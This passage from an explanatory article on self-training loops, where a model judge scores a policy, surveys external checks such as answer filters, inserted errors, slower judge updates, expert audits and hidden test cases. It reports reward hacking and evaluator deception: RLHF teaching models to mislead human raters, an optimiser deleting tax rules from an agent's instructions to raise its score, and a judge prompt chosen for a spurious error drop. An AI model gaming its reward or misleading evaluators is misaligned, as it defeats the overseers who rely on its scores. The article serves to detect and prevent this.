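The filter is also an external anchor, since it runs the programs. But it establishes only that a task has a definite answer, which is not always enough. In experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, majority-vote training collapsed on the DAPO problems even though they all have definite answers. The filter also wouldn't stop a program that counts prices "below" the limit when the specification asks for "at most", because that program gives the same wrong count every time.

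A filter of this kind has to cover every task. When Pu and colleagues let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. When they let through 40%, accuracy at predicting outputs fell to 0.4%. A team tracking only the average over a broader group of tests would have missed this drop, because that average was still slightly above its starting level.

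In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5%. By step 500, accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter. Oddly, the late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start, but single runs may vary this much. The strict filter also had a drawback, because late in its run fewer than 1% of the tasks that the model proposed entered training, and progress stopped.

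### When no answer can be checked

A summary of a meeting or a description of a photograph has no answer key. A team can insert errors on purpose, as Park and colleagues did, so that it knows where the errors are.

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train a judge of responses about images, starting from Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. For open questions, the model wrote two responses and then rewrote one of them with false details, keeping its style and length. In one example, a downtown of glass skyscrapers became a quiet suburb of colonial brick buildings. The unaltered response counts as the better one because of how the pair was made. The judge then compared the two in both orders, and the researchers trained it on its own reasoning from the pairs it got right both times. They ran four rounds.

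The results varied widely by category. The table gives the judge's accuracy on two benchmarks of paired responses, where random guessing would score about 50%.

| Benchmark and category | Before training | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: general | 29.7% | 50.3% |
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 30.4% | 51.4% |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general | 59.0% | 59.1% |
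| Multimodal RewardBench: knowledge | 50.6% | 55.6% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: visual questions | 56.5% | 68.9% |

The judge improved by 21 points on hallucination, the category closest to the inserted errors, but only from well below chance to about chance. Its score there was also unstable, falling from 52.9% after the second round to 42.6% after the third. Its safety score hardly changed, and Lin and colleagues point out that they had inserted no harmful content.

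For questions with short answers, the method uses a vote instead of inserted errors. The model answers each question 16 times, and its most common answer counts as the better one if at least five responses agree. Majority-vote training uses the same signal and has the same weakness when the majority is wrong. The judge nevertheless did better on reasoning and visual questions when it trained on majority answers than when it trained on answer keys. This was partly because the majority method produced more training examples, and its advantage shrank when the researchers equalised the amounts.

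Inserted errors are a limited guide to a policy's own errors. If the model mistakes the grey cushion for a cat, both responses may mention the cat, and the label reflects only what the rewriting changed. The method also discards every pair in which the judge misses the inserted error, so it mostly makes the judge more reliable at catching errors it could already catch sometimes. However, the share of pairs kept rose from 19% at the start to 43% by the fourth round.

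A team could also audit the judge by giving it the same answers with inserted errors each round and counting how many it accepts. A rising count would show that the judge has become more lenient, but this audit would not detect whether the policy's own mistakes have become more convincing, as happened in Zhou's experiment. Detecting that change requires someone with the relevant knowledge to check a fresh sample of accepted answers. Even a small sample is informative. If 20 of 100 accepted answers turn out to be wrong, the true share of wrong answers among those accepted is probably between 13% and 29%.

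Fixed rules can check some parts of an answer, such as its format. In Wahi's loops, a rule's rejection of a change stands even if the judge approves the change. Over about 50 iterations, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of those changes had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

### Changing the judge more slowly

A team without labels can still decide how often the judge changes. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, studied this in a simulation small enough to calculate every outcome. Each output is a sequence of four symbols from a set of eight, so there are 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that the judge has no access to. The policy and the judge are small neural networks, and the judge starts as a rough approximation of the true quality. The table shows averages, with five random seeds for the baseline.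 The last column is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Version | Final quality | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated at every step (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen judge | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Judge updated a tenth as often | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Slower updates and a small labelled set | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Continuous correction with the true quality | 2.21 | 0.99 |

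In the baseline, true quality rose in the first round and then nearly stopped rising, while the judge's scores kept climbing. By the third round, the policy produced almost the same output every time. Freezing the judge preserved its ranking of the outputs but hardly raised the final quality. Sarr suggests that slower updates worked better because the policy had time to explore before the judge drifted. The last row is an upper limit, since a real team would not have the true quality of every output. Averaging the scores of several judges raised the final quality to 1.75, mainly by preventing one bad run.

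This illustrates how such a loop can behave, but it is not evidence about language models. Sarr also tried several settings for most versions and reported the best, so the difference between 1.91 and 1.98 could easily be luck.

*Co-rewarding* found a similar pattern in a real language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on DAPO problems. When the method updated its reference model during training, the accuracy of its self-made labels rose steadily. With a frozen reference model, accuracy stayed at around 25%, and with ordinary majority voting it rose briefly and then fell to zero.

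### When the outside check is wrong

People notice many problems that model judges miss. In one of Wahi's cases, a program would run out of memory under sustained load. An expert gave it 1 out of 5 for robustness, but the model judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional naming.

But that program had not been trained to please the expert. Zhou cites *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which showed that training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its evaluators. The mechanism is the same as with a model judge, so organisers also need to audit human raters by giving them some answers with errors that only the organisers know about.

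Labels can be wrong too. In Wahi's contract work, a program converted reviewers' comments into labels. Whenever a certain piece of text was missing from a record, the program marked the clause as compliant, even if the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required but was labelled compliant. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and counted this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved the agent's score but made its work worse. A better judge would not have helped, because the judge had applied the label correctly.

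Wrong labels do more damage when the errors are systematic, as with Egashira and colleagues' faulty checkers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested this by flipping correct rewards. Flipping up to 30% of them at random preserved the update's direction, because the errors on different questions cancelled out. In theory, a 30% random flip rate only shrinks the expected update to 40% of its size. Flipping the same share by a rule, which chose the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers, destroyed the direction. The errors in Wahi's labels also followed a rule, since they always marked violations as compliant.

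The software around the judge can fail in the same systematic way. Another of Wahi's loops rewrote a code judge's instructions to bring its scores closer to those of experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no scores, and the evaluation program silently filled in a 3 for every score. Since 3 was nearer to the experts' average than the judge's real scores were, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the empty guide as the best version.

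Some checks that appear external still depend partly on a model. Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 software directories in Wahi's benchmark, and a model tuned to imitate them scored the other 39. Wahi argues against treating a model's judgments as ground truth, but acknowledges that the benchmark does this.

### Matching the checks to the errors

| Check | Errors it can reach | Errors it can miss | When to apply it | Effect |
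|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden audit | Any error on questions with known answers | Errors on other kinds of task | Every round | Reveals drift |
| True labels for some questions | Wrong majority answers and wrong verdicts | Misconceptions that no labelled question tests | Throughout training | Corrects training |
| Running self-made tasks | Tasks that fail or have no single answer | A misreading that gives consistent results | Every task | Keeps bad tasks out |
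| Unit tests | Faulty behaviour on the tested inputs | Untested inputs and wrong expected outputs | Every program | Corrects training |
| Object detectors | Invented objects | Wrong colours, positions and relations | Every answer | Corrects training |
| Inserted errors | Deference, and errors the judge sometimes catches | The model's own misperceptions | Every round | Trains or audits the judge |
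| Impossible test cases | Leaked answers | Sincere mistakes | Every evaluation | Reveals cheating |
| Expert review | Errors that take knowledge or careful looking to find | Errors the policy has learned to make convincing | A fresh sample every round | Reveals drift, or corrects training if used as the reward |
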